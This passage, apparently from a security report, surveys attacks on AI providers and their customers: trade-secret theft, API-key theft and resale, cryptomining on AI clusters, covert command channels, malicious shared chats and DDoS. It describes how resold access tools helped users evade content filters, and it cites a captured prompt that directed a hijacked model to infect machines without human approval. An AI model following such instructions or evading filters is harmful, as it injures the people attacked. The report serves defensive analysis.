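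In January 2026, a jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires proof that the thief intended or knew that his conduct would benefit a foreign government. The Justice Department said in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* that he had acted for the benefit of the People's Republic of China. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts because he found too little evidence of that intent or knowledge, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. The judge had to decide what Ding intended while he was taking the files, between May 2022 and April 2023, and Ding applied to a Chinese government programme for technical talent only later in 2023.

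The August ruling called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Twelve days later, Chhabria sentenced Ding and called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". The first description fits a man acting for himself better than an agent backed by a government, though a state can also use a disorganised thief.

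Chhabria sentenced Ding to about a year in prison and ordered him to pay over $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine. The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

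In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up incubator MiraclePlus, and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. The department says MiraclePlus funded Zhisuan, but MiraclePlus denies having invested, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry said the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets.

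This is a rare case in which a court examined an AI thief's motive in detail, and the jury and the judge disagreed about it. Both versions would fall under the same motive in VERIS, but the distinction matters to a defender because an engineer acting for himself belongs in RAND's third tier, while one working for an intelligence service could have fourth-tier resources.

Ding's lawyers told the court that Zhisuan is defunct. His arrest may have ended it, but even without the arrest, a start-up would have needed a lot of money and hardware to build what Google's files described.

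### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

In 2023, before Hacktron's visit, a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed upcoming technology, and took details of the company's AI designs. The intruder did not reach the systems that held GPT's code and user data, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI never disclosed that hackers cracked its internal messaging system*, which summarises a New York Times report. A staff forum is one of the places where Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would expect methods to leak.

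OpenAI told its staff and board about the intrusion in April 2023, but the public learned of it only in July 2024, from the Times. GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn't tell us* describes the hacker as a private individual and reports that employees worried that if one person could get in, China could too. The former employee Leopold Aschenbrenner said OpenAI fired him after he raised security concerns with the board. OpenAI denied this and disputed his account of its security, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*.

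The hacker's motive is unclear. A private individual might have hoped to sell the designs or might just have been curious, and either motive would explain wanting to read what OpenAI's engineers were planning.

### Has anyone stolen a frontier model's weights?

None of these cases is a confirmed theft of weights from a frontier lab. Ding took plans for data centres, the 2023 intruder took design details, and Hacktron went no further than the code. RAND's 2024 study counts one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, citing Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. Both developers had already shared the files with selected outsiders, so nobody had to break into either company to get them.

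The lack of a confirmed break-in is only weak evidence that nobody has succeeded. OpenAI kept the forum intrusion from the public for more than a year. Many of the national security experts RAND spoke to said that the vast majority of the major state operations they knew of had never become public. Google said it saw no such attacks on its models in 2025, which is some evidence against undisclosed break-ins, but its statement covers only one company and the groups it tracks.

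Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the provider may not notice the theft. A company that sold access to a stolen model would risk discovery, because anyone could compare its answers with the original's. An intelligence agency could avoid this comparison by running the model only on its own computers.

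## How is paid access to models stolen and resold?

Someone who only wants a model's answers can use a stolen customer account instead of stealing the model's weights. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024), written for the security firm Sysdig, describes an early case. The attackers broke into a server running a vulnerable version of Laravel, a framework for building websites, and stole the credentials for a cloud account that could run Claude. They also had a script that could check stolen credentials against ten AI services, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and Google.

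The attackers could test a key without running up a bill by asking Claude for an answer with a maximum length of -1 tokens, which is impossible. If the key had no access to the model, the request would have produced an "access denied" error. It instead produced an error about the maximum length, so the attackers knew that the key worked.

Traces of a reverse proxy suggested that the attackers planned to sell access without letting buyers see the stolen keys. According to its documentation, the proxy won't use any Amazon key that has logging switched on, for reasons of "privacy".

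Brucato estimated that such a theft could cost the victim over $46,000 a day. The sum assumes that the attackers use everything Amazon's quota allowed for Claude 2, which was 500,000 tokens a minute, in four regions at once, at an average of $0.016 per thousand tokens:

$$\frac{500{,}000}{1{,}000} \times \$0.016 \times 60 \times 24 \times 4 = \$46{,}080$$

This figure is a worst case, not a bill anyone received. The same traffic would cost about $69,000 at Anthropic's current prices for Fable 5.2 if half the tokens were output. Later in 2024, Sysdig raised its figure to over $100,000 a day, based on the price of the more expensive Claude 3 Opus, according to CyberInsider's *LLMjacking attacks escalate*. By then, attackers had begun enabling models that the account's owner had never turned on.

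Some real bills have been large too. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* mentions three recent victims: an organisation that lost nearly $1 million, an AI testing organisation that lost $600,000 in credits through one stolen key, and a software architect who was billed $25,000. Cases like these become known because they are extreme, so they are a poor guide to the typical loss.

### Where the keys come from

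People were stealing keys before the practice had a name. In 2023 a user called Discodtehe searched public code on Replit, a collaborative coding site, and claimed to have found over 1,000 working OpenAI keys. One stolen account had a usage limit of $150,000. Vice's *People Are Pirating GPT-4 By Scraping Exposed API Keys* reports that Discodtehe gave access away for free because "If we have enough people they might not ban us all." Dark Reading's *Cybercrooks Scrape OpenAI API Keys to Pirate GPT-4* (2023) reports that, according to the security firm GitGuardian, more than 50,000 leaked OpenAI keys were on GitHub alone.

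Thieves also get keys from infostealers, malware that copies passwords and other secrets from a person's computer. Okta, which sells sign-in security, examined a batch of this stolen data that someone released for free on Telegram in August 2026. Free releases are a common way to advertise paid subscriptions. The batch came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries and contained 24 API keys for AI services that still worked.

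Login tokens were far more common in the batch than working keys. A thief who loads a stolen token into another browser can often skip both the password and the second login check. Okta found 561 tokens for Anthropic, 164 of which had not expired. It concludes that most of the infected machines held AI-related login tokens, but this is true only if Google's tokens are counted. Those were on 4,144 machines and open Gmail as well as Gemini. Anthropic's tokens were on 404 machines, or about 7 percent.

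A third source is the software that developers build with. In March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility for hiding a credential stealer in several popular coding projects. One was LiteLLM, which connects applications to many AI providers and so may have access to several companies' keys. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that the attack could have exposed many AI keys. But TeamPCP made its money by working with ransomware and extortion gangs, so AI access may have been a by-product of the theft.

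### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

The most detailed account of a resale business comes from a lawsuit Microsoft filed in December 2024 against ten unidentified people. Microsoft accused them of abusing its Azure OpenAI Service, which lets businesses run OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* calls the network Storm-2139 and divides it into users, creators who wrote the tools, and providers who adapted the tools and sold access, often at several price levels.

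Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) explains how the service worked:

1. A user typed a description of an image into a program called de3u.
2. De3u sent the request to a reverse proxy, which forwarded it to Azure with a stolen key.
3. Azure generated the image and charged the customer who owned the key.
4. The proxy saved a copy on a rented Amazon server and passed the image to the user.

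De3u also tried to stop Azure from rewriting prompts to make them safer, and told users when a filter had rejected a prompt, which helped them learn what the filters would let through. The proxy software has the same name as the proxy Sysdig found, but it is open source, so the shared name doesn't show that the same people were involved.

Microsoft's two accounts differ on where the keys came from. Its public post says the group used credentials scraped from public sources. Its complaint alleges systematic theft from multiple Microsoft customers but says it is unknown exactly how the defendants obtained all the keys. At least one defendant had been active on a site that trades in breached data.

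According to the complaint, the buyers generated thousands of harmful images. Of the seven users it describes, four made sexual images of celebrities without their consent, and would have had good reason not to use their own names. The other three, who appear to live in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, don't seem to have made anything that broke Microsoft's rules. They may just have wanted cheaper access. Microsoft says the defendants devised the scheme at least partly to avoid paying for licences and tokens.

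Seven people are a tiny sample of the customers. An email sent to Microsoft's lawyer described one proxy with over 3,500 users, though Microsoft suspects that some of the people who wrote in were members trying to blame each other.

The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025 the company named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It dropped its claims against a developer in Illinois to avoid complicating a possible criminal case, but kept the right to bring them again. It also said it was preparing to refer people to law enforcement in the US and abroad. It asked for damages that could total $500,000 to $6.25 million on each of two copyright claims, based on at least 2,500 violations. There is no known judgment against the four, so the description of the network remains Microsoft's allegation.

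Cancelling the stolen keys ended that round of abuse in September 2024, but the complaint says the defendants continued their scheme until at least January 2025.

### Operation Bizarre Bazaar

A year later, a business called silver.inc was selling access to more than 30 language model providers. Cohen and Fogel (2026) report in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* that it charged 40 to 60 percent less than the normal price, advertised on Discord and Telegram, and accepted PayPal and cryptocurrency. They work for Pillar Security, which sells protection against such attacks.

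Cohen and Fogel describe a supply chain with three parts. Bots scan the internet for AI servers that anyone can use without a password. Machines linked to silver.inc then test which models each server runs and how good the answers are, and silver.inc sells the access. The tests came two to eight hours after public scanning, on average, which could mean that silver.inc runs its own scanners or that it reads the results of other people's scans. If it uses other people's results, those people may have nothing to do with the sale.

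Pillar's honeypots, decoy systems set up to record attacks, logged 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. Pillar reports an average of 972 sessions a day, which would reach that total in only 36 days, so the honeypots may have run for only part of the period. Over the full two months, the average would be about 565 a day.

The 35,000 sessions also include other attackers' activity, so the total is only an upper limit on what silver.inc did. By late January, 60 percent of the traffic came from a separate campaign looking for servers that used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to files, databases and other tools.

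The decoys imitated servers that companies run themselves, often with free software such as Ollama, rather than a frontier provider's systems. The owner of such a server would lose computing time but wouldn't usually get a bill from Anthropic or OpenAI. If silver.inc really sold access to those two companies' models, it presumably got that paid access elsewhere. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that a marketplace existed than that its operators attacked frontier services.

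In *LLMjacking*, another Sysdig post, Morin (2026) treats the operation as confirmation of a 2024 prediction that thieves would turn LLMjacking into a business. They had probably already done so, since Storm-2139's providers were selling access in 2024.

### Fake accounts and free credits

A reseller can also get cheap access without stealing from customers, by signing up for free trials in bulk. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described tools that automate every step of opening an account, including the puzzles and text-message checks meant to keep out bots. One China-linked group tried to use a script that registers premium accounts and immediately cancels them, presumably to keep the trial without paying. Another, which has targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia, used a program called Claude-Relay-Service to pool many Claude, Gemini and OpenAI accounts.

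Pooling programs spread a heavy workload over many accounts, so that each one looks like an ordinary customer's. If the provider closes an account, the program can send the next request through another. These programs are public, and some people use them to share the cost of subscriptions.

Okta's *Free tokens for sale* examines Poison Claude, a relay, which is a service that forwards customers' requests to model providers. Its operators explain on their website that they pool accounts with free bonus credits, such as the $100 that Amazon gives new cloud customers, and charge 5 to 15 percent of the official price per token. A $100 credit brings in $5 to $15, so the operators profit only if each account costs them less than that. This helps explain why they need automated sign-ups or a very cheap supplier. A configuration mistake on the site also revealed that the relay had 872 active users.

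Start-up programmes offer much larger credits. Google offers up to $350,000 to AI start-ups and Anthropic up to $100,000. A relay called Ecomagent says it uses start-up credits to sell Claude cheaply. Google's maximum is worth 3,500 of Amazon's $100 credits, but start-ups have to apply, so automated sign-ups are less likely to work.

Okta also recorded over 105,000 automated attempts to sign up for an AI video service from 251 internet addresses. Its technical post gives the period as June 1, 2023 to July 1, 2026, or about 93 attempts a day. However, Okta's shorter account, *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026), says they took place over one month in 2026. The "2023" is probably a typo for 2026, which would make the rate about 3,500 a day.

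When attackers abuse free credits, no customer receives an unexpectedly large bill. The company that offered the credits absorbs the loss, which it may find hard to distinguish from ordinary marketing costs.

### The OpenCode theft

In October 2026 attackers stole API keys from OpenCode, which makes a widely used AI coding agent. Its Console service stores a team's keys in one place, so that colleagues can use the models without seeing the keys. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026) reports that the attackers got into an old system that OpenCode was shutting down. OpenCode said the breach affected 1.4 percent of Console users. The coding agent doesn't send keys to the company, so people who used only the agent were not at risk.

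Some developers lost hundreds of dollars and several reported charges of more than $1,000, according to UA.News' *Incident at OpenCode Console affected 1.4% of users*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. Anthropic and Google blocked the keys they thought the attackers had taken. OpenAI returned the credits its API customers had lost, and OpenCode said it was also arranging refunds.

OpenCode linked the breach to "a large scale distillation attack" but didn't explain how it knew. Nathan Lambert, the researcher who estimated how many tokens Chinese developers had collected, objected to calling it distillation. In a post reproduced in Financiarul's *Breșa OpenCode a adus unor utilizatori taxări de peste 1.000 de dolari* (2026), he wrote that it was unclear why the volume was so high and how it related to training a model. Experts also told TechCrunch that nobody had shown that the attackers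 used the keys for distillation.

The amounts would fit distillation and resale equally well. At $10 per million tokens, $1,000 buys 100 million tokens, so 40 keys with bills of that size would provide 4 billion, about as many as it took to transfer R1's reasoning to smaller models. Heavy overnight use doesn't distinguish a model developer from a reseller either, because anyone with stolen keys has a reason to use them quickly, before the owners notice.

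The prompts would be better evidence, because a developer collecting training data would probably send thousands of similar questions, while a dealer's customers would ask about many different subjects. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI may have those prompts in their logs, but none of them has publicly settled the question. Both explanations could be true, because a relay can save its customers' conversations and sell them as training data.

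### What buyers want

Low prices are the most obvious attraction. The discounts vary a lot with the seller and the source of the access:

| Seller | Source of access | What the buyer pays, compared with the official price |
|---|---|---|
| silver.inc | Exposed servers and other unauthorised access | 40–60% |
| Grey-market sellers, according to Okta | Fake sign-ups and other sources | 10–30% of the subscription price |
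| Poison Claude | Pooled bonus credits | 5–15% per token |

Other buyers want anonymity. The provider sees the reseller's account and perhaps its internet address, and the buyer can pay in cryptocurrency without giving a name. Kirk notes that this makes it harder for investigators to trace an attack using a stolen AI account. Anonymity is probably part of the appeal for the espionage groups Google tracks, which can presumably afford a subscription. It is only partial, since the relay can read every prompt.

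Many buyers in China cannot get an account, and Okta found that Chinese-language sellers seem to outnumber English-language ones and to operate on a much larger scale. At the AI video company, the most common email domain among the suspicious sign-ups was qq.com, a popular Chinese service.

It's hard to separate the effect of the regional ban on demand from that of price. If Chinese buyers cared only about access, dealers could charge more than the official price. The large discounts suggest either that buyers also care about price or that dealers with almost no costs are undercutting each other. As the distillation cases showed, some of the largest buyers may be AI developers who want answers in bulk as training data. They have reason to want a low price, a hidden identity and access from China.

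Demand appears to be rising. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports Google's finding that average prices for AI accounts on underground marketplaces more than doubled during 2026. Kasada (2026), a security company, says that sales of paid AI accounts on the criminal marketplaces it watches rose from 6 a day to 3,845 in one quarter, while supply stayed about the same. That would be possible only if dealers already had a huge unsold stock. A change in one large marketplace, or in how Kasada counts sales, might explain much of the increase.

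Buyers are also easy to cheat. One vendor sold $40 accounts for the video service by falsely promising that each would become a paid membership when its free trial ended. Some sellers of stolen logins try to reassure customers with 24-hour support and money-back guarantees, according to Gizmodo's *There's a New Black Market Just for Stolen ChatGPT and Claude Logins*.

### Who pays for a $1,000 bill?

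Suppose a reseller gets the API key of the firm behind the contract-checking app. The reseller's customers use it to send 50 million tokens to Fable 5.2 and receive 15 million in return. At Anthropic's prices, the input costs $400 and the output $600, so the firm gets a bill for $1,000.

A reseller that charges half the official price, as silver.inc did on average, takes in $500 for usage officially priced at $1,000. At a tenth of the official price, which is typical of Poison Claude, it would take in $100. The reseller pays for a proxy server and perhaps for the key, but not for the use of the model. A thief who shares the key for free, as Discodtehe did, can run up the same $1,000 bill and earn nothing.

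The provider's costs are harder to estimate. At RAND's 2024 figure of half a cent per thousand tokens, the computing for this example would cost $325. The table uses $400 to allow for a newer model. The other assumptions are that the chips would otherwise have been idle and that the reseller charges half price. The go-between is a company like OpenCode that stored the key and lost it.

| Who pays for the refund | Software firm | Go-between | Provider | Reseller |
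|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | −$1,000 | $0 | +$600 | +$500 |
| The provider | $0 | $0 | −$400 | +$500 |
| The go-between | $0 | −$1,000 | +$600 | +$500 |

Unless the provider refunds the firm with its own money, it profits from the theft, at least in the short run. It still has reasons to stop the theft, because angry customers may leave and some of the reseller's buyers might otherwise have paid full price. A provider whose chips are fully booked also has to turn away other work to serve the thief's customers. If it could have sold that computing power at list price, refunding the firm costs it $1,000 in lost sales instead of $400.

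The reseller keeps its $500 in every case, so refunds protect the victim but don't make theft less profitable. A spending limit reduces the profit. If the firm had capped the key at $100, the reseller would have taken in $50 and would need ten times as many keys to make $500. Okta's batch of stolen data from almost 6,000 computers contained only 24 keys that still worked.

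## Can a service's storage, hosting and machines be taken over?

People who steal API keys want a model's answers. Other attackers instead want the service's processors, somewhere to store or pass on data (a file store, a saved conversation, or a workspace where a model runs code), or a web address that people trust.

### Why miners like AI machines

Cryptocurrency mining turns computing into money. Miners' machines compete to solve a numerical puzzle by making enormous numbers of guesses, and the winner receives new coins. Most miners join a pool, which shares out the coins according to how much guessing each member has done. Graphics chips (GPUs) do many simple calculations at once, so they are good at both guessing and running neural networks.

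An Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, costs $3 to $4 an hour to rent. If it could mine 20 cents' worth of coins in that hour, anyone who rented it for mining would lose about $3, but a thief would make 20 cents because somebody else pays for the chip and the electricity. Theft therefore makes mining profitable on hardware that would otherwise be far too expensive, and the victim can lose many times what the thief gains.

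### ShadowRay

The best-known cryptocurrency-mining attacks on AI machines exploit Ray, a free program that spreads AI work over a cluster of computers. Anyone who can reach Ray's control panel can run any program on the cluster without a password. Anyscale, which maintains Ray, considers this a feature because its documentation tells users to keep Ray on a closed network, but many users leave it open to the internet.

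The security firm Oligo Security named the first wave of attacks ShadowRay. MITRE's *ShadowRay* dates it from September 2023 to March 2024 and lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the sectors it hit. Oligo found hundreds of compromised clusters and estimated that the machines involved might be worth almost a billion dollars. The estimate seems to rest on rental prices, which reached $858,480 a year for one machine on Amazon's cloud. At that price, a billion dollars would rent about 1,165 machines for a year. The estimate doesn't measure what the miners earned. One of them ranked 148th out of 3,216 in a mining pool, which hardly suggests earnings near a billion dollars.

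A second group of attackers was at work by late 2025. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, describe how the group, which called itself IronErn440, took over a cluster:

1. The attackers sent a harmless test job to Ray servers across the internet. The job made each vulnerable server contact an address they were watching, so they could see which ones would obey.
2. A second job counted the processors in the cluster and claimed 60 percent of them, leaving enough for the owner's work to continue.
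3. Ray's own scheduler then spread the mining program to every machine in the cluster.
4. The program disguised itself as an ordinary system process and shut down any rival miners it found.
5. The hijacked machines began looking for more Ray servers to attack.

GitLab, which hosted the attackers' code, removed it on November 5, 2025. Five days later the attackers were using GitHub. When GitHub also removed their code, they had a new account there within two hours. The abstract of a June 2026 conference talk, published by OWASP (2026), describes the campaign as still active and growing.

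Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers open to the internet, up from a few thousand in the first campaign. They confirmed only a portion of these as vulnerable or compromised, and some of those counted were honeypots.

One hijacked cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. At roughly $3,000 a year per machine, or 34 cents an hour, that is about a tenth of the rent for one A100, so most of the machines can't have contained expensive AI chips. The attackers looked for A100s and hid a miner on at least one cluster that had them, but they also took whatever ordinary processors they found. XMRig, the mining program in most of these cases, is best known for mining Monero, a currency designed to be mined on ordinary processors. AI clusters probably attract miners partly because they are large and badly guarded.

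Neither of Oligo's reports names a frontier provider as a victim. The first lists OpenAI among Ray's users, but using Ray is dangerous only if outsiders can reach it. The OpenAI keys that Oligo found on compromised machines belonged to OpenAI's customers.

### Mining on the customer's side

The mining cases from 2026 follow the same pattern, involving software that companies run themselves, often to connect their apps to a provider's models. Help Net Security's *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (2026) describes PoeLLM, malware that has been spreading since April. Most of its victims appear to run vulnerable versions of Ollama, which runs open models, or LiteLLM, which connects apps to AI providers and which TeamPCP also attacked.

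Microsoft (2026) investigated intrusions into three AI systems belonging to businesses and found cryptocurrency miners on two. On the first, a LiteLLM gateway, the attackers collected the keys to AI providers and then prepared the machine for mining. On the second, a document-search tool called RAGFlow, the attackers took only credentials. On the third, which ran the workflow program Kestra, the attackers searched for secrets and installed a miner.

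In June 2026 the security firm Darktrace caught someone mining cryptocurrency on another LiteLLM gateway. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the machine also had access to Amazon Bedrock, which offers hosted AI models. A reseller could have used that access to generate thousands of dollars' worth of answers a day. The miner may not have noticed the access, or may have had no customers for it. Mining needs no customers, so it is an easy way to make money from any hijacked machine.

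Some attackers want both a model's answers and computing power. The security company Symantec set up a decoy AI service and received the complete instructions for an attack agent designed to use a working model. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) reports that the instructions directed the model to find new targets, steal their data and install cryptocurrency miners, taking up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The hijacked model's owner would pay for the planning, and the owners of the newly infected machines would pay for the mining. Symantec did not let the agent run, so the instructions are evidence of what the operators wanted but not of how well the attack works.

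A frontier provider's inference servers are a less likely target for cryptomining. They don't normally accept jobs from strangers, and an intruder would be close to the model weights and customers' conversations, which are worth far more than mined cryptocurrency. Mining would also be hard to hide there. The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026) describes malware that reports GPU use as 0 percent and gives a falsely cool temperature of 36 to 46 degrees Celsius. Those readings could fool the owner of an idle machine, but 0 percent use would look suspicious on a server that is busy answering customers.

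### A noticeboard inside OpenAI

In July 2025, Microsoft's incident responders investigated an intrusion that had gone on for months at one organisation. They found a backdoor, a hidden program for controlling a computer from outside, that received its commands through OpenAI's services. Microsoft (2025) described the backdoor, called SesameOp, that November.

The backdoor relied on OpenAI's Assistants API, which let developers build custom assistants and stored the assistants' descriptions and messages. The intruders used this stored text to communicate with the backdoor. They left an encrypted command in an OpenAI account, and the backdoor fetched it, deleted it from the account and ran it. The backdoor then posted the encrypted results for the intruders to collect. None of these steps used a model, and according to OpenAI's records, the account had made only a limited number of API calls.

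The intruders gained concealment. Free storage was of little use to them, because compressed commands take up almost no disk space. A program that keeps contacting an unknown server may set off an alarm, and the defenders can then block the server. But traffic to OpenAI looks like an employee using an AI tool, and many companies couldn't block it without interrupting their own work. Microsoft judged that the intruders wanted to stay for a long time to spy, which makes concealment especially valuable.

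It is debatable whether anything was stolen from OpenAI. Microsoft found no security flaw in the Assistants API and doesn't say whether the intruders used a stolen key or opened the account themselves. OpenAI disabled the key and the account. It already planned to retire the API in August 2026, but an attacker could use any service that stores text and returns it later in the same way.

In a smaller example from Microsoft's 2026 investigation, the intruders on the Kestra system used Kestra's own store to save some of the data they had collected. Here too the benefit was concealment, because defenders had fewer separate files to find, and the store belonged to the victim rather than to a frontier provider.

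A more ambitious design uses a model's answers instead of its provider's storage. TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) describes CLOSEDQUORUM, which queries DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini about what to do next, counts their answers as votes and acts on the winning one. Cisco Talos, which analysed the malware, has not confirmed its use in a real attack, and the public sample contains dummy credentials (Neely, *When command and control moves into model APIs*, 2026).

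Attackers can get similar concealment without an AI service, so spies would still have many other ways to hide even if AI providers prevented this kind of abuse completely. PoeLLM finds its command server by reading four words in a poem on GitHub, and the operator changes the words whenever the server moves. A backdoor installed alongside SANSAR looks up its server's address on the Ethereum blockchain.

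### Shared chats and published pages

Most chatbots let a user publish a conversation at a public link. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that criminals had been using this feature since early December to spread malware. They got a chatbot to write realistic instructions for a common task, such as freeing up disk space, that presented a harmful command as the solution. They then published the chat and bought advertisements that led people to it. Readers who copied the command into their computer installed the malware. The criminals used ChatGPT, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok. Google said it had not seen anyone abuse shared chats this way before.

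On Macs, the malware was a version of ATOMIC, an infostealer that takes browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and files. A chat on a provider's website could therefore lead to AI accounts being stolen and sold.

Criminals have since made the pages more convincing. The Decoder's *Attackers abuse shared ChatGPT and Claude chats to spread malware* reports that some used ChatGPT's ability to display code to build a complete fake error page inside a shared chat. Others published Claude chats that looked like help from Apple.

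Anthropic also lets users publish artifacts, which are small documents or programs that Claude has made. In July 2026 somebody published one that imitated the download page for Claude's desktop app. It had more than 7,000 views before Anthropic removed it, according to TechRadar's *Hackers hid dangerous malware on a page hidden in Anthopic's Claude.ai domain*, and at least 29 organisations were infected within two days. That is about one organisation for every 240 views, but the true rate could be higher because Huntress, the security firm that found the campaign, probably didn't see every victim.

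These criminals wanted the provider's web address rather than free hosting, since a web page costs almost nothing to host and they were already paying for advertisements. Huntress' *The AI Attack Surface* explains that people recognise the platform and its branding, which makes the instructions look legitimate. Security tools are also less likely to flag a link to a well-known site. The asset at risk is therefore the provider's reputation, which each successful campaign damages slightly.

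Removing a page can come too late, because a campaign may need only hours. OffSeq's *Threat Actors Abuse claude.ai Shared Chat for ClickFix Malvertising Campaign* reports that after one campaign that used shared Claude chats, Anthropic banned the accounts involved and added further protections. Google has tried to restrict advertisements for such pages. A provider could also publish users' pages at a separate, less familiar address. Honest users would then find it harder to convince a colleague that a link is safe, but that seems a minor drawback.

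### Is storage worth stealing?

Storage is so cheap that a thief would have to take an enormous amount of it to match the value of one stolen API key. The table is based on three assumptions: ordinary cloud storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte per month, an A100 rents for $3.50 an hour, and a token takes up about four bytes of text. Answers are priced at Anthropic's rate for Fable 5.2 output.

| Resource | Price | What $1,000 buys |
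|---|---|---|
| Storage | $0.02 per gigabyte per month | 50,000 gigabytes for a month |
| Processor | $3.50 per hour | About 12 days on one A100 |
| Model's answers | $40 per million tokens | 25 million tokens, or about 0.1 gigabytes of text |

One gigabyte of answers would therefore cost

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000{,}000 \text{ bytes}}{4 \text{ bytes per token}} \times \frac{\$40}{1{,}000{,}000 \text{ tokens}} = \$10{,}000$$

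Storing that gigabyte for a month would cost 2 cents, or 500,000 times less. Some storage costs more, such as storage that a model can search, but even at 100 times the assumed price, a month would cost $2.

Stolen storage would also be hard to sell, because buyers would lose their files when the provider closed the account, whereas buyers of stolen answers keep the ones they have already received. Someone with illegal files might still prefer to keep them in a stranger's account, but their motive would be concealment, as with SesameOp.

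These cases don't support ranking theft of storage as a separate motive. The people behind SesameOp were spying, and those who published the fake pages wanted to infect computers. VERIS's motive "aid in a different attack" fits what both groups did with the AI services. Mining is different because the miners wanted to make money with the processors.

People may steal storage for its own sake without anyone reporting it. A thief who filled a terabyte of someone else's account would add about $20 to the monthly bill, which few victims would investigate and no security firm would write up. But a thousand such thefts would cost the victims only $20,000 a month in total, less than half of Sysdig's worst-case figure for the cost of one day's use of a single stolen cloud account.

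## Who tries to disrupt a service or run up its costs?

Some attackers want an AI service to stop working, or to cost its provider more than it earns. In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, they use many machines at once to send the service more traffic than it can handle. They can also send far fewer requests, each designed to keep the model working for an unusually long time. AI providers have faced DDoS attacks since at least 2023, while most of the evidence on the second method comes from experiments.

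### The 2023 attack on ChatGPT

On November 7, 2023, ChatGPT and OpenAI's API had partial outages for about two and a half hours. A major outage the next morning lasted almost two hours, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT is down again*. *Cyberattack Strikes OpenAI* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first blamed high demand for newly announced features. The company later said the traffic looked like a DDoS attack, but did not name an attacker.

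A group called Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility on Telegram. SecurityWeek reports that the group targeted OpenAI because it was an American company that, the group alleged, cooperated with Israel and opposed the Palestinians. Peterson, the FBI agent who investigated the group, says in *Affidavit* that the group also threatened further attacks unless OpenAI changed its chatbot's behaviour and dismissed its head of research.

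A group can easily claim credit for an outage it didn't cause. In March 2024, the group posted a screenshot showing that Facebook was down, among boasts about its own attacks, but a third party told Peterson that Facebook's trouble was internal.

The evidence on ChatGPT is better. Peterson's team bought access to the group's attack tool for $600, and he later examined records of more than 35,000 attacks launched with it. He matched many of those launched from the administrator's account to attacks the group had claimed. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) charges two Sudanese brothers and alleges that the group used its server to attack OpenAI on November 7 and 8, and the API of xAI's Grok in January 2024. Peterson concluded that people based in Sudan led the group, although some early reports had linked it to the Kremlin. CrowdStrike, a security firm, also considers the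 indictment strong evidence that the group was not a front for a government.

The brothers' motive is less clear. Krebs on Security (2024) reports that the FBI saw the famous attacks as effectively advertisements for a rental service. Customers paid as little as $150 a day for up to 100 attacks. But Martin Estrada, the US attorney for the Los Angeles region, considered the motive mainly ideological, "with financial sprinkled in", according to Stars and Stripes (2024).

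The demand that OpenAI dismiss a researcher supports Estrada, since the group had no obvious way to profit from it. However, the group also promised to force OpenAI to admit that the outage was a DDoS attack, which would be good publicity for anyone selling attacks. Which motive mattered more is important to OpenAI because political attackers might lose interest if the company changed its behaviour, but a business looking for publicity would keep attacking whatever service was most famous.

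### Outages with no known attacker

On January 27, 2025, DeepSeek limited new registrations because of what it called "large-scale malicious attacks". TechTarget's *NSFocus DeepSeek AI hit with well planned DDoS attacks* (2025) supports this account, reporting that the security firm NSFocus detected three waves of DDoS traffic between January 25 and 27. Ordinary demand may have added to the load, since DeepSeek's app had just become hugely popular.

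Nobody has publicly established who sent that traffic, and it could have been a rival, a protester or a vandal. The Record's *OpenAI rival DeepSeek limits registration after ‘large-scale malicious attacks’* notes that DeepSeek didn't answer questions about the traffic's source. Chinese state media outlet Global Times' *DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks, US IPs among thousands targeting Chinese AI start-up* emphasised American internet addresses. Those addresses are weak evidence, because attackers can relay traffic through other people's machines, as Anonymous Sudan did.

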